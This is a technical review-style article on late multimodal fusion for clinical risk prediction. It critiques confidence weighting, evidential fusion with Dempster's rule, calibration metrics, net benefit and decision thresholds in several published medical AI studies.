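Both kinds of per-case weight help when the blur leaves the image model with low confidence. They make the error worse when the model is confident and wrong, and the steeper weight increases it more.

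Confidence is also a poor guide when a disease is rare. At a base rate of 10%, a model that has learned nothing from its input predicts 10%, which is 90% confidence that the patient is healthy. A model that has found good evidence of pneumonia might predict 40%, which is 60% confidence. Weighting by confidence favours the uninformative model and gives 22%, lower than the plain average of 25%. Weighting each prediction by its distance from the base rate, in logits, would avoid this. Most benchmarks for these methods have many classes, where the problem is less obvious.

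### Does confidence weighting work in tests?

Zhang and colleagues weight each network by its *energy score*, −T·log Σ exp(zₖ/T), where zₖ is the network's logit for class k and T is a temperature. Lower energy gives a larger weight. The score depends on the size of the logits as well as their spread. With T = 1, logits of 4, 0 and 0 give an energy of −4.0, while logits of 5, 5 and 5 give −6.1, so a network that scores all three classes equally can get more weight than one that clearly favours a single class.

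The raw score did not track the loss well enough, so the method adds a penalty during training. It records each case's average loss over several passes through the data and penalises the network if a case with a higher past loss gets a larger weight. The networks train together on the fused prediction's loss and their own losses, so this is not late fusion in the strict sense, although each network still makes its own prediction.

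They tested the method, QMF, after corrupting half of the inputs with random noise in images or blanks in text. The datasets were photos of dishes with recipe text, social media posts labelled by sentiment, and indoor scenes recorded by colour and depth cameras. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Data | Noise | Better single input | Fixed weights | QMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes | none | 86.5 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
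| Dishes | strong | 43.9 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| Posts | none | 75.6 | 76.9 | 78.1 |
| Posts | medium | 69.5 | 63.5 | 73.9 |
| Scenes (SUN RGB-D) | none | 56.8 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| Scenes (SUN RGB-D) | strong | 42.9 | 47.3 | 48.6 |

With medium noise on the posts, fixed weights did worse than the text network alone, while QMF did better than both. On the scenes, QMF's gain was about one point at most.

Cao, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Dynamic Fusion*, reran QMF and the fixed weights on another set of indoor scenes, NYU Depth V2. Under strong noise, fixed weights scored 60.6% and QMF 60.2%, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported 52.0% and 55.6%. Fixed weights were also slightly ahead with less noise and with none. All the gaps in the rerun were under half a point, so the methods tied. Under strong noise, fixed weights scored more than eight points higher than in the original comparison,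 so QMF's original gain may be largely due to a weak baseline.

Cao and colleagues add a second condition to the theory, that a modality's weight should rise when the other modalities' losses rise. This condition adds nothing for two modalities whose weights sum to 1, since one weight can only rise if the other falls. Their method predicts each network's probability for the true class, uses it to set the weights, and reduces the weight of whichever network has the flatter predictions. It beat fixed weights by 1.3 to 2.0 points on NYU Depth V2. On CREMA-D, the clips of actors expressing emotions, it beat them by 8 points under medium noise but by only 0.6 when the noise varied over time, as it might in a real recording.

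Random noise is probably an easy test, because a noisy picture looks unlike anything in the training data. An X-ray from the wrong patient looks like any other X-ray, so the image model should be just as confident about it, and no weight based on that confidence can reveal the mix-up.

### Fusion by evidence

A probability of 50% can mean that a model has found equal evidence on both sides or that it has found none. *Evidential* methods try to separate the two. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, replace the last layer of each network with one that outputs an amount of evidence, eₖ ≥ 0, for each of K classes. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is. With S as the sum of these parameters:

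- belief in class k: bₖ = eₖ / S
- uncertainty: u = K / S
- probability of class k: pₖ = (eₖ + 1) / S

The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1, as if the model were dividing one unit of belief among the classes and leaving part of it unassigned. For pneumonia, K is 2:

| Evidence for and against | Probability | Belief for | Belief against | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
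| 3 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 39 and 9 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The last two rows have the same probability but very different uncertainties. The first row shows a weakness for medical use, because the model assigns a 50% probability when it has no evidence about a patient, whatever the base rate.

*Dempster's rule* combines two such opinions. It multiplies every part of one by every part of the other and keeps the products that are compatible, such as pneumonia with pneumonia or pneumonia with unassigned. It discards the products that contradict each other and rescales the rest. If C is the total of the discarded products, the rule is:

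bₖ = (bₖ¹bₖ² + bₖ¹u² + bₖ²u¹) / (1 − C)

u = u¹u² / (1 − C)

The superscripts 1 and 2 label the two models. The original rule also allows belief in groups of classes, such as "meningitis or concussion". As *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (2022) explains, that can require up to 2ᴷ numbers, so the method keeps only the belief in each single class and the unassigned part.

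An opinion with an uncertainty of 1 changes nothing, so a network that assigned this uncertainty to a uselessly blurred X-ray would have no effect on the result. When both uncertainties are zero, the formula becomes the product rule without the base rate.

The rule handles disagreement less well. Suppose the image model has 3 units of evidence against pneumonia and none for it, and the note model has 39 for and 9 against. Their uncertainties are 0.40 and 0.04. The fused probability of pneumonia is 0.60, and the fused uncertainty is 0.03, lower than either model's. The fused uncertainty never exceeds the lower of the two, because 1 − C can't be smaller than u¹ + u² − u¹u². A doctor who relied on the fused uncertainty to flag doubtful cases would miss patients whose X-ray and note contradict each other.

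Han and colleagues tested the method mainly on several descriptions of the same image. It classified 92.0% of faces in one collection correctly, compared with 84.4% for the best method that used a single description. They did not compare it with a fixed average of separate predictions. Zhang and colleagues did, and found the method 0.8 points less accurate than fixed weights on clean photos of dishes but 5.4 points more accurate under medium noise. On SUN RGB-D, it was less accurate than fixed weights at every noise level.

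### Zadeh's example

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. Two doctors examine a patient. One assigns 99% belief to meningitis and 1% to a brain tumour. The other assigns 99% to concussion and 1% to a brain tumour. Their beliefs are compatible only on the tumour, where the product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the conflict, C, is 0.9999. Dividing 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1, so the result is certainty that the patient has a tumour, which both doctors had almost excluded.

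One reply is that the rule is correct and the error is in the inputs. If the first doctor has truly ruled out concussion and the second meningitis, a tumour is the only diagnosis left. But few doctors or networks can justify a probability of exactly zero. The postal-digit classifiers failed under the product rule for the same reason.

A second reply is to *discount* each source, moving a share of its belief to the unassigned part to allow for its being unreliable. A very small discount changes the answer completely:

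| Discount on each doctor | Tumour | Meningitis | Concussion | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The discounted answers are sensible, since one of the doctors is probably right and nobody knows which. However, the unassigned share is still small after a nearly total conflict. Ronald Yager's rule moves the conflicting products to the unassigned share instead of discarding them. In this example it leaves 99.99% unassigned, which gives a hospital reason to get another opinion but does not help with the diagnosis.

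The networks of Han and colleagues can't reproduce Zadeh's example exactly, because their evidence is finite and some belief always stays unassigned. This unassigned belief protects the result only if the network estimates its uncertainty well. Discounting works best when reliability is estimated from evidence outside the model, such as its accuracy on past blurred X-rays. Conflict between inputs is not always a fault, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) criticises Dempster's rule for assuming that inputs are consistent and overlooking cases where they complement each other.

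### What does evidential uncertainty measure?

The uncertainty is supposed to show how much evidence a network has, but each training example contains only an input and a diagnosis, not the amount of evidence. Suppose a network has seen some patients with a certain kind of X-ray, and a share q of them had pneumonia. The main part of the training loss is lowest when the predicted probability is q and S is infinite. For two classes, if the predicted probability is q, the loss from this part exceeds its minimum by about 1/(2S). This part of the loss therefore pushes the uncertainty towards zero however few patients the network has seen.

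A second part of the loss counteracts the first by penalising evidence for the wrong class. When half of similar patients are ill and half are healthy, evidence for either class is wrong half of the time. In this case, if the penalty has its full weight of 1, the combined loss for one network is lowest at an uncertainty of about 0.75, even with unlimited data. A high uncertainty can therefore mean either that evidence is lacking or that the disease is hard to predict. The loss also doesn't train the network to handle blurred X-rays if its training set has none.

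The measurements support the criticism. Zhang and colleagues calculated how strongly each kind of weight correlated with the network's loss on the photos of dishes. Under strong noise, the correlation was 0.27 for evidential uncertainty, 0.49 for plain confidence and 0.74 for QMF. Evidential uncertainty also had the weakest correlation under weaker noise and without noise.

Another approach is to learn from past cases how the models' predictions and the true class occur together. Sidheekh, Tenali and colleagues do this in *On the Robustness and Reliability of Late Multi-Modal Fusion using Probabilistic Circuits* with a *probabilistic circuit*, a network of sums and products that represents a joint probability distribution. The circuit computes the probability of each class given the available predictions. On digits that were both written and spoken, its performance fell less under noise than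 that of a weighted average, a small neural network or the noisy-OR rule, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). It was also better calibrated with one modality missing, but in that test the other rules were given zeros for the missing modality, whereas a weighted average could have used the remaining prediction alone.

### Must confidence fall when an input is removed?

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, propose that a trustworthy classifier should never become more confident when it loses a modality. They measured how often existing methods break this rule. With CPM-Nets, which handles missing inputs, confidence rose in 3% of removals on a set of bird photos with text and 44% on a set of animal photos. They then added a penalty to the training loss equal to the rise in confidence after a removal, and the rate on the animal photos fell to 29%.

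The rule does not always hold, even for perfect predictions. In the hospital with 1,000 coughing patients, where patch and fever are independent given the diagnosis, a patient without a fever has a 4.7% risk of pneumonia based on the note alone, which gives 95% confidence that the patient is healthy. If the X-ray then shows a patch, the correct risk is 23% and confidence falls to 77%, so removing the X-ray raises confidence. This happens for the 105 patients with only a patch, and removing the note has the same effect for the 105 with only a fever. A perfectly calibrated system would therefore break the rule in 10.5% of removals.

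Ma and colleagues justify the rule by the fact that additional inputs can't reduce the information about the class, but this holds on average. In the hospital, average confidence rises from 90.0% with one input to 92.7% with both. It doesn't have to rise for each patient, because new evidence can contradict the old. Applying the rule to the patients with only a patch would mean either lowering the correct 95% for the note alone or raising the combined confidence from 77% to 95%, which would understate their risk.

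The penalty may still be useful when contradictory evidence can explain only a small share of the violations. It raised the accuracy of CPM-Nets on clean data by 0.5 to 1.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. With heavy noise on one of the two modalities of the bird data, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.1%, although results varied widely between runs there too. The log loss of CPM-Nets on clean data hardly changed on any of three datasets, so there is little sign that the penalty improves the probabilities.

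### Unequal confidence between modalities

Fusion also goes wrong when one model is systematically more confident than the other. In *Confidence Falls Short*, Huang, Wu and Yang (2026) found that on CREMA-D the audio network was too confident when it was wrong, and the video network was not confident enough when it was right. To explain this, they compared the direction of change that lowers each network's ordinary loss with the direction that makes its predictions more certain. The two directions partly agreed for audio but were unrelated for video, so learning to classify barely increased the video network's confidence. The same happened when they trained each network alone, so separate training does not avoid the problem.

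Their theorem concerns a weak modality whose inputs leave the class ambiguous. As the network approaches the best possible predictions, further training stops making it more certain. This is correct, since a network that can't tell two emotions apart should be unsure. The weaker modality's lower confidence is therefore a fault only if it is lower than the network's accuracy justifies.

The remedy, MaxCR, compares the two networks' confidence during training. If the gap is large enough, it penalises the more confident network's top probability and rewards the other's. After training, it averages the two networks' predictions with equal weights. On KSounds, a set of video clips with sound, accuracy rose from 64.6% with feature concatenation to 75.2% with MaxCR, and the ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.038.

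Only part of that gain comes from correcting confidence. MaxCR trains its audio and video networks separately, and they were only 1.6 and 0.4 points more accurate, respectively, than ordinary single networks. Versions that adjusted confidence with standard methods, such as label smoothing, reached about 73%. Separate training and averaging probably account for most of the improvement. The right baseline would be a plain average of ordinary, separately trained networks.

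### Clinical designs

Recent hospital models use these ideas, but their published results rarely isolate the effect of per-case weights. In Al Jorf and Shamout's *MedPatch* (2025), encoders turn vital signs, X-rays and text into small pieces, or tokens. A calibrated predictor gives each token a confidence score, and the system makes one prediction from the tokens that score at least 75% and another from the rest. It combines these with each modality's own prediction and one based on which modalities are present. Each patient's tokens are grouped by confidence, but the final weights are the same for all patients.

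For predicting death in hospital, the system's AUPRC was 0.558, compared with 0.519 for an average of the separate predictions, though the confidence intervals overlap. Without the token sorting, the system still reached 0.549, so most of the gain came from its other parts. For 25 clinical conditions, its AUPRC was 0.614, against 0.519 for the average, but the discharge notes alone reached 0.601. Equal weights did badly there because they diluted the one strong input, the discharge notes, which summarize the stay and are written at its end. Removing the temperature scaling from the token confidences lowered the AUPRC by 0.001 for mortality and not at all for the conditions.

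Ruan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate and reliable ICU outcome prediction*, used Dempster's rule to combine structured records and notes from 38,469 intensive-care patients. Their networks store typical cases, called prototypes, and discount the evidence from each one by its distance from the new patient. If a patient is far from every prototype, almost all belief is left unassigned. This safeguards against bad inputs better than the evidence layer of Han and colleagues, provided the encoder doesn't map those inputs near a prototype.

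For mortality, the best version had an AUROC of 0.853, compared with 0.840 for feature concatenation using the same text encoder. Ruan and colleagues did not test a fixed average. They report a 27% lower Brier score, with a best score of 0.118, as a gain in reliability. But 11.8% of the patients died, so predicting 11.8% for everyone would score 0.104, which is better. This is probably because the class weighting counted each death 7.5 times as much as a survival, which trained the models as if half the patients died. The probabilities need a base-rate correction before they can be used to judge the fusion.

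They also split the data into four kinds of record and four kinds of note and combined all eight with Dempster's rule. AUROC and AUPRC were worse than with two sources. Dempster's rule assumes independent evidence, but vital signs, treatments and nursing notes about one patient overlap heavily.

*JI-ADF* (Nguyen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to true per-case weighting. Its skin lesion classifier makes one prediction from two photographs, one from patient details such as age, and one from both together. A small *gating network* takes the logits of all three as input and outputs three weights that sum to 1. The system's AUC was 0.866, compared with 0.848 for the best of eight other systems. The gate did slightly better than a fixed average of the same three predictions, according to a bar chart without exact figures.

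A gate of this kind is a flexible form of stacking, and it can learn that a certain combination of predictions usually means one model is wrong. But its only inputs are the logits, so if a blurred photograph and a sharp one produce the same logits, both patients get the same weights. Developers could also give the gate a direct measure of image quality, such as sharpness, and include deliberately blurred images in its training data.

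## What does a fused probability tell a clinician?

A doctor who sees a calibrated prediction of 40% still has to decide whether it is high enough to act on, which depends on how bad it is to miss the disease compared with treating someone who doesn't have it. A model that ranks patients well can lead to worse decisions than no model if its probabilities are wrong near the point where doctors start to act.

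### From a probability to an action

Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has pneumonia and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. Treating a patient whose probability of pneumonia is p does more good than harm on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The two sides are equal at the *decision threshold*, t:

t / (1 − t) = H / B

A hospital that treats every patient with a fused probability above 20% counts one missed case as equal to four needless treatments, because the odds at 20% are 1 to 4. With a 10% threshold, one missed case equals nine needless treatments.

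Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest a way to find the threshold without talking about odds. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%. The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Suppose a drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect and has no other drawbacks. Its benefit equals its harm at a 10% risk of heart attack, where it prevents one attack and causes one side effect per 100 patients. If it prevented a fifth of attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

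People can reasonably choose different probability thresholds for the same treatment decision. A surgeon needs to know whether an ovarian tumour is malignant before choosing between advanced and conservative surgery. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) report in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that clinicians from several countries settled on a range of 5% to 40% for this decision. A fused model that outputs only "yes" or "no" has one threshold fixed in advance for every doctor and patient.

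### Net benefit

*Net benefit* measures how good the decisions are at a given threshold:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Net benefit is the number of ill patients the model selects for treatment minus the number of healthy ones, after converting the healthy ones into the same unit. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0. In the hospital where patch and fever are independent given the diagnosis, 100 of the 1,000 coughing patients have pneumonia. The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 patients for several ways of choosing whom to treat.

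| Strategy | AUROC | Threshold 5% | Threshold 20% | Threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.500 | 53 | −125 | −800 |
| Image model alone | 0.750 | 55 | 38 | 0 |
| Average of the two models | 0.855 | 75 | 41 | 0 |
| Product without the base rate | 0.855 | 36 | 34 | 0 |
| Product with the base rate | 0.855 | 75 | 41 | 27 |

The three fused models rank the patients identically, so they have the same AUROC. But at thresholds of 5% and 20%, the product without the base rate leads to worse decisions than the image model alone. It assigns a 3% risk to patients with one finding, although 23% of them are ill, so doctors would send them home. The average does as well as the correct rule at these two thresholds. At 50% it selects nobody, because it assigns a 40% risk to the 45 patients with both findings, 36 of whom are ill.

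*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives two conditions that explain such results. A model beats treating nobody exactly when the share of ill patients among those it selects is above the threshold, and it beats treating everyone exactly when the share among those it leaves out is below the threshold. At a 5% threshold, the product without the base rate leaves out 955 patients, of whom 64 (6.7%) are ill, so treating everyone would be better.

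Using a model that overestimates risk can be worse than treating nobody. When the phrase in the note only describes the patch, the product rule gives 150 patients a risk of 80%. At a threshold of 50%, doctors would treat all of them, 60 ill and 90 healthy, for a net benefit of −30 per 1,000, compared with 0 for treating nobody. The fused model's AUROC is still 0.75, equal to the image model's.

Net benefit also helps a hospital decide whether to add a second modality. At a threshold of 20%, adding the note to the X-ray increases net benefit by just under 4 per 1,000 patients. This is equivalent to finding one more ill patient for every 267 notes, after allowing for false alarms, which is worthwhile if doctors write the notes anyway. If the second modality were a CT scan, the hospital would also need to consider the cost and the radiation. Vickers and colleagues suggest subtracting such harms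 from the net benefit before comparing models.

### Default cut-offs and the F1 score

Many studies classify a patient as positive if the fused probability is at least 50%. This threshold is appropriate only if a missed case is exactly as bad as a false alarm.

Khan, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Multimodal Risk Prediction Framework for Severe COVID-19 Outcomes*, used late fusion to predict which COVID-19 patients would need intensive care. One model used measurements from the emergency department, such as oxygen saturation, and another used a single CT slice per patient. Khan and colleagues tried several weights for averaging the two probabilities and chose equal weights because they gave the highest F1 score. Of the 157 test patients, 27 went to intensive care.

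| Model | F1 | AUROC | Patients flagged | Intensive-care patients found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records alone | 0.30 | 0.715 | 13 | 6 of 27 |
| CT alone | 0.42 | 0.772 | 30 | 12 of 27 |
| Joined features | 0.40 | 0.772 | 8 | 7 of 27 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.782 | 11 | 9 of 27 |

The average has the best F1 score and AUROC but finds fewer intensive-care patients than CT alone. Khan and colleagues describe missed intensive-care cases as more dangerous than false alarms. If a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm, using the CT model would have led to better decisions than using the average. If it is nine times as bad, flagging all 157 patients would have been better than using either.

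The drop in cases found is probably a calibration problem. The CT model gave 30 patients a probability above 50%, but only 12 of them needed intensive care, so it was overconfident in that range. Averaging lowered the predictions, and the average looks underconfident, since 9 of the 11 patients it put above 50% needed intensive care. A cut-off well below 50% would probably suit the fused model better, but choosing one requires calibrated probabilities. Khan and colleagues report no calibration results and list calibration and net benefit as future work.

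The comparison is also uncertain because fusion improved the AUROC by only 0.010, and with 27 positive cases the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.055. Khan and colleagues write that they chose the weight on validation data, but their table of patient numbers has only a training set and a test set. If they used the test patients to choose the weight, the F1 score of 0.47 is too optimistic.

In the breast cancer study by Yang and Hu, the 50% cut-off labelled 103 of the 201 patients as free of cancer after drug treatment, but 56 of those 103 (54%) still had it. By Hoessly's condition, using no model and assuming that every patient had remaining cancer would have led to better decisions at that threshold, even though the pooled AUROC was 0.795. Yang and Hu suggest several ways to choose a better cut-off, including the *Youden index*, which is sensitivity (the share of ill patients flagged)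 plus specificity (the share of healthy patients not flagged), minus 1. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the index in their 2024 guidance, because maximising it implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence, whatever the harms of misclassification.

If a model is miscalibrated in a consistent way, developers can instead find the cut-off from cases with known answers. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) tests this for emergency triage. It first fixes the ratio of harms, then picks the cut-off on each model's probabilities that minimises total harm on cases reviewed by experts. In the guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, the same approach lowered the best cut-off for an ovarian tumour model from 10% to 6%, because the model's probabilities were too low. This corrects the decision but leaves the displayed probability wrong, so a doctor who sees 7% and has a personal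 threshold of 10% would still make the wrong choice.

### What should a study report?

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures in the 2024 guidance, using that ovarian tumour model, ADNEX, on 894 women as the example. They recommend that every study report four things:

- the AUROC;
- a calibration plot;
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit, with a *decision curve* that plots it over a range of reasonable thresholds;
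- a plot of the predicted probabilities for ill and healthy patients separately.

The final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps all four. Of the 32 measures, only the F1 score failed both tests. A wrong model can get a better F1 score than the true probabilities, and the score mixes statistical accuracy with usefulness without weighing the harms.

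The women studied had 23% more malignant tumours than the ADNEX model predicted. Recalibrating the model improved every strictly proper score, but accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold got worse. The higher probabilities moved more women above 10%, so the model detected more cancers but also raised more false alarms. Accuracy gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed cancer, whereas using a 10% threshold implies that a false alarm is one-ninth as bad.

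Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it for a calibration plot, and advise small studies to report only the calibration slope and intercept. These are a weaker check because both can look good while the curve is wrong in places. For a late-fusion model, the 200 patients with the disease must also have data for every modality. The COVID-19 study had 135 intensive-care patients in total, which is below the suggested minimum.

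Reporting of calibration and decision curves is improving but incomplete. *The predictive value of machine learning for the response to anti-TNF-α therapy*, a review of 29 studies of a drug treatment for Crohn's disease, found that 20 reported calibration and 16 reported decision curves. One study drew its decision curve over thresholds from 5% to 95%, although the reviewers considered only those between 10% and 50% reasonable for changing the treatment.

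### A worked case from intensive care

Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith report calibration in unusual detail in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025). They predicted whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours. One network processed hourly values of 17 variables, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and a language model pretrained on medical text processed the clinical notes. They trained the two networks separately on 10,978 stays, fitted several combining rules on 2,435 others, and tested the rules on another 2,448, of which about 11% ended in death.

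| Model | AUROC | AUPRC | Deaths above the 50% cut-off | Flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitals alone | 0.855 | 0.485 | 36% | 60% |
| Notes alone | 0.876 | 0.526 | 68% | 37% |
| Average | 0.893 | 0.562 | 52% | 55% |
| Stacking, logistic regression | 0.891 | 0.565 | 38% | 62% |
| Stacking, small neural network | 0.884 | 0.535 | 4% | 92% |

Fusion raised the AUPRC from 0.526 for the notes alone to 0.565 for the stacker. The confidence intervals overlap (0.462 to 0.586 and 0.503 to 0.625), but the difference is less uncertain than the overlap suggests because both models were tested on the same patients. Logistic regression and plain averaging were practically tied. Two more flexible stackers, random forests and one form of boosted trees, scored 0.490 and 0.480, lower than the notes alone.

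The last two columns show that the probabilities differ widely even though the rankings are similar. Only 37% of the patients to whom the notes model gave a risk above 50% died. Its calibration intercept was −1.47, which means its odds were about four times too high. Averaging passes part of this error on to the fused probability, while logistic regression removes it. The stacker had a calibration slope of 0.98 and an intercept of −0.16, so it was close to calibrated.

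At a 50% threshold, the stacker flagged about 103 patients who died and 64 who survived, while the average flagged 139 who died and 115 who survived. Net benefit at this threshold gives equal weight to a false alarm and a correctly flagged death, so the stacker does better, with 39 more deaths than false alarms compared with 24 for the average. The average has the higher F1 score, 0.53 to 0.47. Neither comparison is very informative about an early warning system, which would alert staff at a far lower risk, and the paper doesn't report net benefit at other thresholds.

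### When the two models disagree

Bakumenko and colleagues grouped the test patients by whether each model's prediction was above or below 50%. The patient and death counts that follow are calculated from their percentages.

| Vitals and notes models | Patients | Mean fused probability | Share who died | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 50% | 1,929 | 4.4% | 3.8% | 73 |
| One above, one below | 394 | 31.1% | 27.9% | 110 |
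| Both above 50% | 125 | 67.4% | 66.9% | 84 |

A fused probability of 31% indicates a higher than average risk of death, though a doctor might read it as a sign that the system can't decide. With no information about a patient, a model would predict the base rate of 11%. Patients with similar predictions died at two and a half times that rate and accounted for 41% of all deaths. At a threshold of 20%, a typical patient in this group would qualify for treatment.

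Many of these disagreements probably don't reflect conflicting evidence. In 360 of the 394, the notes model gave the probability above 50%. Its odds were about four times too high, so a raw output of 50% corresponded to a risk of roughly 19%. If the vitals model gave such a patient 20%, the system would record a conflict even though the two models agreed. Comparing the models after calibration would give a more useful warning.

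The group's average doesn't guarantee that each prediction within it is right. Some of these patients may have had a predicted risk of 15% and others 50%, and the paper doesn't give death rates for different predicted risks within the group. A single fused number also can't distinguish a patient whom both models put at 30% from one with predictions of 90% and 5%. A doctor would want to check the second patient's inputs for errors, so it makes sense to display the separate predictions beside the fused one.

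Even a calibrated probability depends on the model as well as the patient, because models that see different inputs place the same person in different groups. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, a study of blood clots in the leg, found that modelling methods with similar AUROCs can give quite different risk estimates for the same person. Bakumenko and colleagues' 31% applies to patients who stayed in intensive care for at least 48 hours and had at least one note, so it is not an estimate for a patient who has just arrived.

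### What do modality shares show?

For each patient, the system also reports how much the vitals and the notes contributed. The stacker adds a weighted logit from each model, after *standardising* the logits by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If c₁ and c₂ are the two weighted values, the share of the vitals is:

share = |c₁| / (|c₁| + |c₂|)

The stacker is a sum, so the shares for the vitals and the notes describe its arithmetic exactly. A doctor can use them to decide which file to open first, and an auditor can use them to notice if the notes suddenly start to dominate. The median share was 63% for the vitals and 37% for the notes.

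Shares are calculated from absolute values, so they don't show direction. If the notes raise the logit by 1.5, their share is 60% whether the vitals raise it by 1 or lower it by 1. Bakumenko and colleagues also display the separate predictions and the full equation, which a doctor needs to interpret the share.

The share also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Suppose a stacker standardizes each model's logits and gives both a weight of 1. The vitals model's logits have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the notes model's have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2. A patient gets 5% from the vitals and 80% from the notes. The vitals logit of −2.94 is almost average, so it contributes 0.04, compared with 1.69 for the notes, and the vitals' share is 2%. Rewriting the same stacker to use unstandardized logits leaves the prediction unchanged, but the contributions become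 −1.96 and 0.69, and the vitals' share becomes 74%. Neither version uses the base rate as its zero point, though a doctor would probably assume so.

A large share doesn't mean that a modality is informative or reliable. The vitals had the larger median share, although the vitals model was weaker on its own. When two modalities overlap, as vital signs and notes about the same patient do, how the regression divides the shared evidence between them is partly arbitrary. If a clerk filed another patient's alarming note in the record, the error would both distort the prediction and give the notes a large share.

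The system can also highlight the words that most affected the notes model, such as "poor prognosis", which raised the risk, and "transfer to step-down" (a move to a less intensive ward), which lowered it. These phrases record judgements that doctors had already made. A doctor who wrote "poor prognosis" and then sees a high fused probability may take it as independent confirmation, although the probability partly reflects the doctor's own opinion. The doctor would then be counting the same evidence twice, as the product rule does.

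### Two figures that mislead

The paper gives the stacker an ECE of 0.133, which would be very poor if correct, since the chest X-ray classifiers described earlier had ECEs of about 0.014. But the predicted and observed rates in the three groups above differ by only 0.6, 3.2 and 0.5 percentage points, an average of about 0.01 when weighted by group size. Errors can cancel within such large groups, so the true ECE is probably somewhat higher, but 0.133 is hard to reconcile with a slope of 0.98.

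The likely explanation is a mistake in the calculation. Each ECE in the paper is about twice the matching Brier score: 0.133 and 0.067 for the stacker, 0.145 and 0.075 for the vitals model, and 0.209 and 0.105 for the notes model. This would happen if the software averaged the gap between each patient's prediction and outcome, instead of first averaging within bins. For a calibrated prediction p, the outcome is 1 with probability p, which leaves a gap of 1 − p, and 0 otherwise, which leaves a gap of p. The average gap is 2p(1 − p), exactly twice the average squared gap of p(1 − p). A perfectly calibrated model with the stacker's Brier score would therefore also get an ECE of about 0.133 from this calculation.

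The missing-modality test exaggerates how much accuracy the system loses. When Bakumenko and colleagues removed the vitals, the AUPRC fell by 0.092, from 0.565 to 0.473. But the notes model scored 0.526 before calibration, so losing the vitals accounts for only 0.039 of the drop. The other 0.053 comes from the isotonic regression they applied to the notes model, which creates ties among its predictions. When they removed the notes, isotonic regression accounted for 0.029 of the 0.109 loss.

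Isotonic regression did correct the notes model's probabilities, lowering its Brier score from 0.105 to 0.072. However, the model's main fault was a uniform overestimate, which Platt scaling could have corrected while keeping the AUPRC at 0.526. Bakumenko and colleagues chose the method with the lowest ECE on the same validation patients they had used to fit the methods, which favours the most flexible one.

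### Moving to another hospital

Suppose a fused model was trained on data from a hospital where 30% of patients have the disease, and a clinic with a prevalence of 5% starts using it. The model predicts a 50% risk for one of the clinic's patients. If the two sites differ only in prevalence, correcting for the base rate multiplies the patient's odds of 1 by (5/95) / (30/70), or 0.123, which lowers the risk to 11%. If doctors treat patients whose risk is above 20%, relying on the uncorrected prediction would lead them to treat this patient when the corrected risk is too low. The 20% threshold corresponds to an uncorrected prediction of 67%.

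If a clinic isn't sure of its prevalence, the model has to be calibrated over a range of predictions. The uncorrected cut-off would be 67% at a prevalence of 5% and 38% at a prevalence of 15%. A clinic whose prevalence could be anywhere in that range needs accurate probabilities between 38% and 67%, while errors elsewhere matter less. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) develops a score on this principle, which averages a model's performance over the plausible range of prevalences and harms.

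The correction also requires that the disease causes the findings. Flores and colleagues consider this reasonable for many diagnoses but not for outcomes that happen later. A patient's blood pressure affects whether the patient dies, so a hospital may have more deaths because it admits patients with worse blood pressure. The model's predictions already reflect blood pressure, so adjusting them for the higher death rate would count the difference twice.

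A model's calibration often changes between sites in ways that prevalence can't explain. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model for narrowed heart arteries, developed on patients of whom 31% had the condition. In Innsbruck, 44% had it, so a base-rate correction would have raised the predictions. They were already too high, with a calibration intercept of −1.04, and too extreme, with a slope of 0.63. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a thyroid cancer model that predicted an average risk of 7% at its original site, where the observed rate was 16%. At the new site it predicted 24%, and the observed rate was 15%. Because the observed rates were nearly equal, a base-rate correction would have changed almost nothing.

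With late fusion, the new hospital can compare each model's predictions with outcomes before showing anyone a probability. Vital signs probably mean much the same in both hospitals, but doctors' abbreviations and note-writing habits may differ. If only the notes model's calibration has changed, the hospital can recalibrate that model and then check the fused probability on patients who have both modalities.

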